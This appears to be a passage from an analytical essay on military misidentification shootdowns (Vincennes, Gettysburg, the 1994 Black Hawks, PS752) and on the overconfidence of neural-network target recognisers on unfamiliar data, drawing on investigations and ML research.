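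After that, anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would have seen data for the wrong aircraft. At least one operator did so, for five seconds, when the strike aircraft now using that number was flying at 448 knots. Two other crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. The similar speeds suggest that they may have seen the strike aircraft's data. But that aircraft was above 11,000 feet, and they remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, so the reused number cannot explain everything they recalled.

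Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft carried the number 4131 during the engagement. This shows that the computers distinguished the two aircraft, but not whether every operator did.

### A climb reported as a descent

The airliner climbed continuously from takeoff until the missiles hit it. The ship's radar measured the climb, the airliner's transponder reported it, and sailors on the Sides saw it on their equipment. Members of the Vincennes's crew nevertheless remembered a descent.

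| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

According to Fogarty, Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The ship's recorder did not cover that circuit, so the timing comes from testimony. Crowe put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, described false reports reaching Rogers over the last minute and 40 seconds.

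One of Fogarty's explanations is that the coordinator confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Crist writes that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, and the coordinator himself recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Mistaking miles of range for thousands of feet of altitude would produce exactly these figures.

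A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new data to fit what they are sure is happening. This is compatible with the first explanation, since a slip could have produced the first wrong altitude and the belief that an F-14 was attacking could have kept people from questioning it.

The figure of 7,800 feet probably has another source, since the airliner passed through that height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one air controller had remembered the reading from that moment, and others who gave the same number may have done so too. The ship's written report later that day described an attacking F-14 at 7,800 feet and descending.

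Rogers's main air-defence adviser did not check the aircraft's true altitude, which was displayed on the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The screen showed the altitude correctly, although Wills, an analyst quoted in American Homefront Project (2025), draws from the Vincennes the lesson that what appears on a screen can be deceptive.

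The display made the mistake easier. It showed altitude only as a number, so an operator had to read it twice, some time apart, to see that an aircraft was climbing. The large screens that senior officers watched could not show current altitude. Crowe recommended marking contacts as ascending or descending on the large screens, and placing vital data so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm or reject any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

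Rogers had weakened that check before the battle by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. A less experienced officer took over as air-defence coordinator and repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons on the console while trying to order the launch. Another operator pressed a request button more than 20 times while waiting for authorisation. Fogarty thought the petty officer had stepped into a leading role because he saw the coordinator as weak, and that everyone then accepted his reports.

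### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He reasoned that an attacker might use Mode III or stay in an air corridor as camouflage, and that even a climbing aircraft at 13,000 feet was low enough to attack.

On this reasoning, almost nothing the crew could have read from their instruments would have cleared the airliner, so the standing order was a larger fault than any misreading. It required crews to assume the worst about every aircraft from Iran until the aircraft proved otherwise. The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent, and approaching without answering could count as hostile intent. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance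 on labelling Iranian tracks.

Crist took the false descent more seriously and wrote that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". The events of the previous two minutes support him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and his adviser urged him to, but he held off because the ship had detected no signals from the supposed fighter. Evidence against an attack had already led him to hold fire once, so a correct report of a climb might have done so again. Fogarty himself wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

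The crew of the Sides reached a different conclusion about the same aircraft. Two operators saw the civil code and the climb and judged it to be a regular airline flight. They said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember being told. The captain considered its height and course, the lack of signals and the F-14's abilities against ships, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it.

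Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner", given the information and time he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon had faulted Rogers's adviser, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. In a memorandum printed with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Secretary of Defense wrote that the one administrative censure Crist had reported should be withdrawn.

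### How Gettysburg's crew lost track of friendly jets

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. The group was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been firing missiles and drones at ships. On 21 December the group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis struck back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

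The Gettysburg's crew had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defence briefing for that night, but it did not reach every unit, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, according to Air Force Times. When commanders switched strike jets to defending the group, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern.

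The ship's equipment was also failing. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025 and quoted by TWZ, describes several intermittent IFF faults: the display sometimes showed stale replies, left out replies in Mode 5, a military mode, or failed to match replies with the radar picture shared between ships. Link 16, the data link between the group's ships and aircraft, had been dropping out for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. Friendly aircraft use Link 16 to broadcast their position and identity, so it should have provided a second way to identify them when IFF failed.

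Other sources of information were degraded too. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shootdown. The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down, and investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both it and Link 16 were working properly. That belief made a missing IFF reply seem like evidence that an aircraft was hostile. A missing reply is only weak evidence of this even when the equipment works, and it is no evidence when the equipment is broken.

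Some radio messages between ships and returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still on their way to the carrier. One was a tanker that had recently refuelled the other. The Gettysburg's crew tagged both as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

If all the friendly aircraft were on deck, anything flying towards the carrier had to be something else. The Houthis had been firing cruise missiles that night, so it was easy to conclude that the jets were missiles. The jets were also descending towards their base, as the Tornado over Kuwait had been.

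### Two missiles and almost five minutes

The Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles within about a minute, beginning at 11.25 p.m. GMT. The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its arc and turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before hitting the sea. Air Force Times reports that the Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet, while Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* says only that the ship tracked it. Both report that the ship did not fire at the third jet.

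The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice the mistake, having seen that what others had identified as a missile was shown in blue, the colour for friends. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by then using it could not have saved the first jet. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

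The delay probably made little difference to the first two jets, because the ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. The third aircraft was still at risk, and it escaped even though the strike group never ordered the ship to stop firing. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have prevented the shot at the second jet. To do that, the admiral would have had to decide within seconds, which would have required a standing expectation that anyone who suspected friendly fire would say so at once.

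### The finding against the captain

Press reports differ on one word of the main finding. TWZ reports that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", while Task & Purpose has "neither reasonable nor prudent". Both add that people at several levels could have prevented it. "Reasonable" usually refers to what a competent officer would have done in the same position, while "responsible" sounds more like a judgement of Hodges's conduct. Anyone citing the finding in a rule or a disciplinary case should take the word from the investigation itself.

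TWZ also quotes a sentence calling the decision "wrong" given "the totality of information available" to the captain. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team could not help him correct it. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Officials said they had taken action against others involved but would not give details.

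The captains of both cruisers acted on false reports and beliefs, but only Fogarty's inquiry, into the Vincennes, called the captain's decision prudent. The findings differed partly because the inquiries used different tests. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information "available to and used by" him, while the later investigators judged Hodges by all the information available. Rogers might have fared worse under the later test, because the correct altitude was easy to see on a console aboard the Vincennes. Fogarty's test might have favored Hodges, although Hodges, unlike Rogers, was not also fighting gunboats.

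U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary leaves out the faults in IFF and Link 16, which the investigation treated as part of the case. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, was more candid when he signed the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the cumulative risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency, and that assessing it would have encouraged people to question more.

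The IFF fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the problem was "across the board" and that the Navy and its contractors were working through the software fixes. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, and had started 15 training initiatives. These figures don't show whether the repairs worked. To show that, the Navy would have to report how often IFF still fails at sea and how quickly crews notice.

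### Misread data and degraded data

On the Vincennes, the altitude data were reliable, but the crew misread or ignored them. Checking the crew's reports against the console would have shown that the reported descent was false, and comparing the supervisor's IFF reading with the computer's would have cast doubt on the identification of the aircraft as an F-14. On the Gettysburg, the crew treated degraded data as reliable. Examining the same display more carefully would have shown them two unknown objects approaching the carrier, and would probably have made them more confident in their mistake.

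A rule requiring officers to confirm a target on the ship's system before firing might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have protected the Super Hornets. Their crews needed someone to check with a source that did not share the cruiser's faults. Such sources existed. The lawyer could see friendly markings on a track that others had taken for a missile, and the investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. A rule reducing a ship's authority to fire when its identification equipment fails could also have helped, but only if someone had told the sailors on watch about the failure.

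## Shootdowns in which a person made the identification

Requiring a person to decide is a common remedy for the faults of automatic systems. The Patriot and Aegis cases are a poor test of it, because the crews saw their targets only as symbols and numbers on a screen. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters in daylight, misidentified them by sight as Iraqi, and shot them down. In 2020, an Iranian missile operator mistook an airliner for a cruise missile and fired without the required approval. All three men misunderstood the situation from the start, and the checks that followed did little to correct them.

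### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

To protect the Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone. The pilots of two F-15s, sent to search the zone for hostile aircraft, mistook the helicopters for Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. They fired one missile at each helicopter, killing all 26 people on board.

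An Air Force accident board completed its investigation in six weeks. Three years later GAO, Congress's investigative office, reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) and corrected it on several points.

The trouble began with the day's flight orders, which gave no times for the Black Hawks, only the words "as required", even though the fighters were supposed to search the zone before anyone else entered it. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft flying over Turkey, knew about the helicopters. According to a chronology in The Virginian-Pilot (1994), the crew had radar and radio contact with them from about the time they took off. Nobody told the F-15 pilots, who therefore had good reason to think that a helicopter in the zone was not friendly.

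The lead pilot queried the helicopters by IFF. The coalition used one Mode 1 code inside the zone and another outside it, and the Black Hawks were sending the outside code. Other Black Hawk crews routinely did the same, because nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the accident board concluded that this explained the missing Mode 1 reply, which put part of the blame on the helicopter crews. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis. With the settings the lead pilot described for some of his queries, his equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code, and the helicopters' Mode 2 codes were correct. The analysts could not establish why he saw neither.

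He may have received a friendly reply. On the day of the shootdown he reported no answer in Mode 1 but a positive one in Mode 4, the encrypted mode. Nine days later he testified that the Mode 4 reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the equipment. Such a brief reply probably looked like a fault to a pilot who thought there were no friendly helicopters nearby. If he had thought there might be some, he would have had good reason to stop and ask about it.

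The pilots twice told the AWACS that they had unknown contacts. Its crew did not mention the Black Hawks, although their equipment was picking up friendly IFF replies from the area of the contacts. The replies began about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over three minutes and then continued without a break for two. In the last two minutes the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the consoles to tell apart. The National Interest's *Tragedy* attributes the controller's silence to the flight orders, which had no details of the helicopters' flight. If so, the same omission misled both the pilots and the AWACS crew, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the crew knew the helicopters had set off into the zone.

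### What the pilots saw

The rules required a visual identification, and each pilot made one pass. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds. He told GAO that he had stayed high for as long as possible because he was worried about enemy aircraft, ground fire and hitting the ground. The accident board, which had the encounter re-created on film, thought the pilots had been too fast, too high and too far away to be likely to see the helicopters' markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons, and neither pilot recognised the difference.

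Even correctly identifying the helicopters' type would not have shown whose they were. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, and he accepted afterwards that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian. So his visual identification rested partly on what he already believed about helicopters in that location.

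He then asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman, who had looked at them for two to three seconds from further away, answered "Tally two". The board thought the lead pilot could reasonably take this to mean two Hinds, but the wingman has said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The officer who examined the charges against the wingman found it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman answered. In that case the wingman would have had to contradict a decision the lead pilot had already made. The wingman was the squadron commander and the lead pilot was a captain, so deference to rank doesn't explain why the wingman didn't object.

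Another person who could have stopped the attack was the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who acted for the operation's air commanders. Standing orders required pilots to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but these pilots did not. He was listening anyway, and was working out what to do if the helicopters were bait for a trap. He testified that he stayed silent because he did not think the pilots had committed themselves to attacking. The accident board said he had no authority to intervene. GAO said he did, although its reviewers thought it hard to predict whether a direct call from the pilots would have changed the outcome.

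Each check narrowed the question for the next. The schedule seemed to rule out friends, so the lack of a lasting IFF reply and the AWACS crew's silence both looked like confirmation. By the time of the visual pass, the pilots were deciding whether the helicopters were Hinds, without considering that they might be friendly. The wingman was asked to confirm that they were Hinds, and the officer on the AWACS heard what sounded like a routine identification still under way. The AWACS's IFF display was independent of what the pilots believed, but nobody compared it with their report. The helicopter crews could have identified themselves, but they were on a different radio frequency and heard none of this.

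### Haste without a deadline

The pilots had far more time than a Patriot crew that sees a missile symbol approaching. Officials told GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody. The F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the no-fly zone. The task force commander blamed rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two more F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. He thought the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance at a shootdown if they had taken the time to involve the chain of command. This is one commander's view of the pilots' motives, but it fits with the lead pilot's failure to make a second pass, which the wingman said in hindsight they should have made.

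About a week earlier, a human check had prevented an attack. Another officer serving as the Airborne Command Element heard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. He had determined that it was outside, and he suspected a trap. The pilots ignored several calls to break off and turned away only when he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player".

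He succeeded because he had his own information about where the aircraft was, had the authority to stop the attack, and insisted. A list of shootdowns is a biased sample because cases in which someone stopped the attack rarely lead to an inquiry, so the list can't be used to estimate how often people prevent such errors. Before the accident, the operation's crews had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

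The military's first corrections, which began the next day, mostly gave people better information. Commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily orders, fitted the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. They required every aircraft to have a positive Mode 4 check, confirmed by voice, before entering the zone. They also tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters. The Air Force later retrained all its AWACS crews and replaced the slides and video it had used to teach visual identification.

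### The airliner on a false course

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counter-attack, Iran put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile launchers to positions around Tehran, some of them near the international airport, but left the airspace over the city open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off at 6.12 a.m. with 176 people on board. Less than three minutes later, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired the first of two missiles at it from a Russian-made Tor-M1 launcher, and everyone on board died.

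Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted it. Iran's accident board published a final report in March 2021. The government of Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, responded three months later with a forensic analysis, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

Iran's explanation starts with an error in the launcher's heading reference, the setting its computer uses to determine which way is north. According to the final report, the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 4.54 a.m., and human error left the reference 105 degrees out. The radar still measured each target's position relative to the launcher correctly, but the display rotated every target around the launcher by 105 degrees, so an aircraft coming from the airport appeared to come from a different direction.

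The size of the error differs between Iran's documents. The earlier *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation*, from July 2020, says that the operator saw targets with 107 degrees added to their direction. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the report's text gives the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees, but its map gives 56. These figures fit the rest of the account if the bearing means the direction in which the aircraft appeared to be flying. Subtracting 107 from 52 gives the true course. Reversing the false and true courses gives the directions from which the aircraft appeared to come and actually came, assuming it was flying straight at the launcher.

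| | True | On the operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of flight | 305°, north-west | 52°, north-east |
| Direction it came from | 125°, south-east | 232°, south-west |

The airliner took off towards the north-west, and the airport lay south-east of the launcher. An error of 105 degrees would change the displayed figures by two degrees, and using the map's figure of 56 would change the true ones by four. With any of these figures, an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be arriving from the direction of Iraq, where an American cruise missile might have come from. A senior Guard commander, Brigadier General Hajizadeh, said the air defence network had already warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night.

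Even with a wrong heading reference, however, a climbing airliner does not fly like a cruise missile. Missile experts consulted by the Government of Canada said the error should not have affected the displayed speed or vertical movement, though they did not know how precisely this launcher showed height. Other aids to identification may have been weak. Russian IFF equipment can use a different radio band from civil transponders, in which case the airliner could not have answered its signal. The Tor-M1 usually has a camera that might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but Iran has not said whether the operator used it.

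### Firing without approval

Iran's procedure required the operator to verify a target with a Coordination Center and receive an order before firing. OPSGROUP, a service that alerts flight crews to airspace risks, quotes the July 2020 report as saying that operators who cannot reach the Center and receive no command "are not authorised to fire".

According to the final report, the operator classified the airliner as a threat and tried to report it 23 seconds later, but the centre recorded no such message. He received no reply and fired 20 seconds after that. He fired again 30 seconds after the first launch, when the first missile had already exploded near the aircraft. Hajizadeh said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but in the report's timeline 43 seconds passed between classification and the first launch. Experts told the Government of Canada that the operator could probably have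 stopped the second missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance.

The rule requiring an order to fire was sensible, but the launcher evidently worked without one, so the safeguard relied on the judgement of the person it was meant to restrain. He was expecting an attack, and his display seemed to show one. The unanswered call gave him no information about the target, so he had only his expectation and the display to go on.

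Since about 4 a.m. the military had required airliners to obtain its clearance before starting their engines, so that its air defences would know which aircraft were civilian. Flight 752 received that clearance 17 minutes before take-off. As with the AWACS and the Black Hawks, part of the organisation knew a harmless aircraft was there, but no public evidence suggests that this knowledge reached the person about to shoot.

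### Canada's criticisms of Iran's account

The Government of Canada accepts the core of Iran's account. It found the misalignment consistent with the launcher's specifications, thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. Canada's agreement carries some weight because it was preparing to seek reparations and had little reason to favor Iran. However, its findings rest partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check.

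The Canadian team that examined the downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 criticised Iran for blaming only one operator. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board treated the military's conduct as outside its scope, so it said almost nothing about training, supervision or the other two or three people who normally crew a Tor-M1, although its final report did review earlier shootdowns, including that of Iran Air Flight 655. The Canadian team also criticised the military's assessment that the risk of misidentifying departing airliners was "low", the decision to keep flights running without warning the airlines, and the bulldozing of the crash site. It had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the system, in which case inexperience would be a poor explanation.

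The two governments disagree most sharply over how long the error went unnoticed. Iran says the launcher was on standby from the move at 4.54 until 6.07, five minutes before the airliner took off. If the radar was off, nobody had much chance to notice the error. The Government of Canada doubts that the launcher was on standby, since one on the highest alert would be unlikely to sit idle for more than an hour, and a move of 100 metres does not normally disturb the heading reference. It thinks the launcher was probably working throughout. Nine other airliners left the airport between 1.30 a.m. and Flight 752's take-off, four of them after the move. The command post should have seen that the launcher was reporting them in the wrong place.

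This is plausible, but Canada does not fully explain why, if the operator had been watching airliners appear to approach from Iraq all night, he fired at none of the others. Perhaps he reported them and the command post told him they were civilian. In that case the need for human approval stopped him from firing several times, but it also hid the launcher's fault until a call went unanswered. The launcher's recorders might settle the matter, but Iran has not given Canada access to them.

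Iran and Canada also explain the failed call differently. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. But it pointed out that an outage should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not said that it did. Overload is the more worrying possibility for anyone who relies on a remote approver, because the line is most likely to be busy during an alert, when the approver is most needed.

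### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. US Central Command described the losses as apparent friendly fire. Press reports said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired, and Iranian pilots have made a rival claim. These accounts do not carry equal weight, and no final investigation seems to be public. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in December. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the case would resemble that of the Black Hawks, and the important questions would be what he had been told and what he could see. If a ground battery fired, it would be more like the Patriot cases.

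On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was rescued. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command also said that the loss followed several Iranian drone and missile launches at shipping and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way.

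According to DeCamp (2026), in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, the New York Times had reported before that statement that the leading theory was that a second F-16 had shot the aircraft down, and the alternative was an Iranian missile. Iran's military also blamed an American misidentification, although it might have been expected to take credit for the shootdown.

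"Incorrect targeting" could describe several failures. The other crew may have mistaken the F-16 for an enemy, or they may have fired at a drone and the missile homed in on the F-16 instead, as Patriot missiles probably homed in on the Hornet in 2003. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. Until the investigators report their findings, the case is not good evidence for any particular rule about who confirms a target.

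None of these public accounts links the 2026 losses to AI. First statements seldom describe the software behind a targeting decision, so AI could still have been involved, but anyone who cites Kuwait or Hormuz as a failure of automated target recognition is guessing.

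## Testing a target recogniser outside its training conditions

No public inquiry has blamed a shootdown on a neural network, so the evidence on how such networks fail comes mostly from tests. Many tests overstate a network's accuracy because the training and test images come from the same conditions. In war, the network will also receive out-of-distribution data, which differ from its training data in the object, sensor, angle, weather or surroundings. Accuracy often falls sharply on such data, while the confidence score may hardly fall.

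### Why networks are confident on unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a network to put as much of the score as possible on each image's correct label. Ordinary training data contain no images that should score low for every class, so nothing in training lowers the scores on unfamiliar inputs. Those scores depend on how the network's formula happens to extend beyond the data.

For one very common kind of network, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that it extends badly. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The whole network is then a patchwork of linear formulas, each of which applies in one region of the possible inputs. The number of regions is finite, so if an experimenter keeps multiplying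 an input x by a larger constant α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each raw output changes at a steady rate, and the class whose output rises fastest pulls ahead without limit. For almost any x there is therefore a class k for which

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

where p_k is the softmax score of class k. The proof assumes only that no two classes have outputs changing at identical rates in the same region, which normal training is very unlikely to produce.

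A toy classifier shows the effect. Its only input is the brightness x of an echo, and its raw outputs are max(0, x − 1) for "missile" and max(0, 3 − x) for "aircraft". Suppose every echo in its training data had a brightness between 0 and 4.

| Brightness | Raw output, missile | Raw output, aircraft | Score for missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.9991 |
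| 16 | 15 | 0 | 0.9999997 |

An echo of brightness 16 is four times brighter than anything in the training data. The engineers have no evidence about what would produce such an echo, but the classifier gives it the highest score in the table.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. Software that stretches every image to the same contrast would also cancel a simple change in brightness. The theorem therefore does not prove that an image classifier will be overconfident, which Hein and colleagues measured separately. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded its average top score on other kinds of image. They then trained a second network to also give low scores to images of random noise.

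| Test images | Average top score, ordinary training | Average top score, with noise training |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, the top score cannot go below 0.1, so the extra training worked almost perfectly on noise. It made no difference to the scores for photographs of other objects. The result for photographs matters most for target recognition, because an unlisted vehicle looks much more like a listed one than like noise.

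Dividing all the raw outputs by a constant, a common way to correct confidence scores, cannot reveal the extreme cases in the theorem, and neither can rejecting answers with low scores. But learned classifiers don't have to be overconfident. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which bases its scores on an input's distance from the training examples, gives every class nearly the same score when the input is far from those examples.

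### The Air Force test

The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson, an intelligence official, described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time. A user who trusted the 90% figure would expect 10 mistakes in 100 answers, but the program would make about 75.

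The story rests on Simpson's remarks, and no data from the test seem to be public. He did not say how many images the Air Force used, what counted as a correct answer, or whether the 90% was an average confidence score. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from his account which of them caused the poor performance. Military Times, retelling the story in 2026, attributes the 25% to "real conditions", but Defense One described only a test. The case fairly illustrates a problem that published studies confirm, but its numbers are too poorly documented to base a rule on.

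Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that algorithms become brittle when their data contain too much of one view and too little of others. More varied data would surely have improved the accuracy. A company building driverless cars can collect such data by filming more streets, but the Air Force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle.

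### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses image recognition to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. The most quoted figures on its accuracy come from Bloomberg in 2024. As the Kyiv Independent relays them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. There is no figure for soldiers in snow, so Maven's disadvantage there is unknown. The false alarm rate is also missing, and without it a high detection rate could just mean that the system labels too many objects as tanks.

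Newer figures come mainly from a 2026 book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that the success rate of some models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Another review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. On one raid, however, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

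These numbers are probably a poor guide to Maven's performance today. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, when the models were not adapted to the country, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. No newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public. Manson told NPR (Burnett and Kelly, 2026) that she had heard claims that the errors could be limited fairly well, and that this needed continual testing.

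In the one public comparison, the machine did worse than humans, although one Maven team member told Manson that a machine could not be worse than a human. The team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, also said that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

### Why near-perfect benchmark scores mislead

Researchers without access to military data use public image sets. The standard set for radar images is MSTAR, which American military research agencies released in the 1990s. It shows ten military vehicles. Researchers usually train on images taken with the radar looking down 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test on images taken at 15°. Networks now get about 99% right, and Zhou and colleagues consider the test nearly exhausted. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on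 MSTAR.

The two angles are almost the same, and so is the ground, since most of the public images come from one location. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much the shared ground helps by blanking out the vehicle. Shaya set the central 96-pixel square of each 128-pixel-wide image to zero in both training and testing, which left only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings visible, it scored 98.5%. The vehicle is enough for a high score, but a network can classify most images correctly without it, and the headline figure of 99% doesn't show which information a given network uses.

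In MSTAR, the ground differs slightly from one class of vehicle to the next. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the correlation between background and class to the background's texture and its brightness relative to the target. Researchers had warned about this as early as 2004, so the continued use of MSTAR as the main benchmark is hard to excuse.

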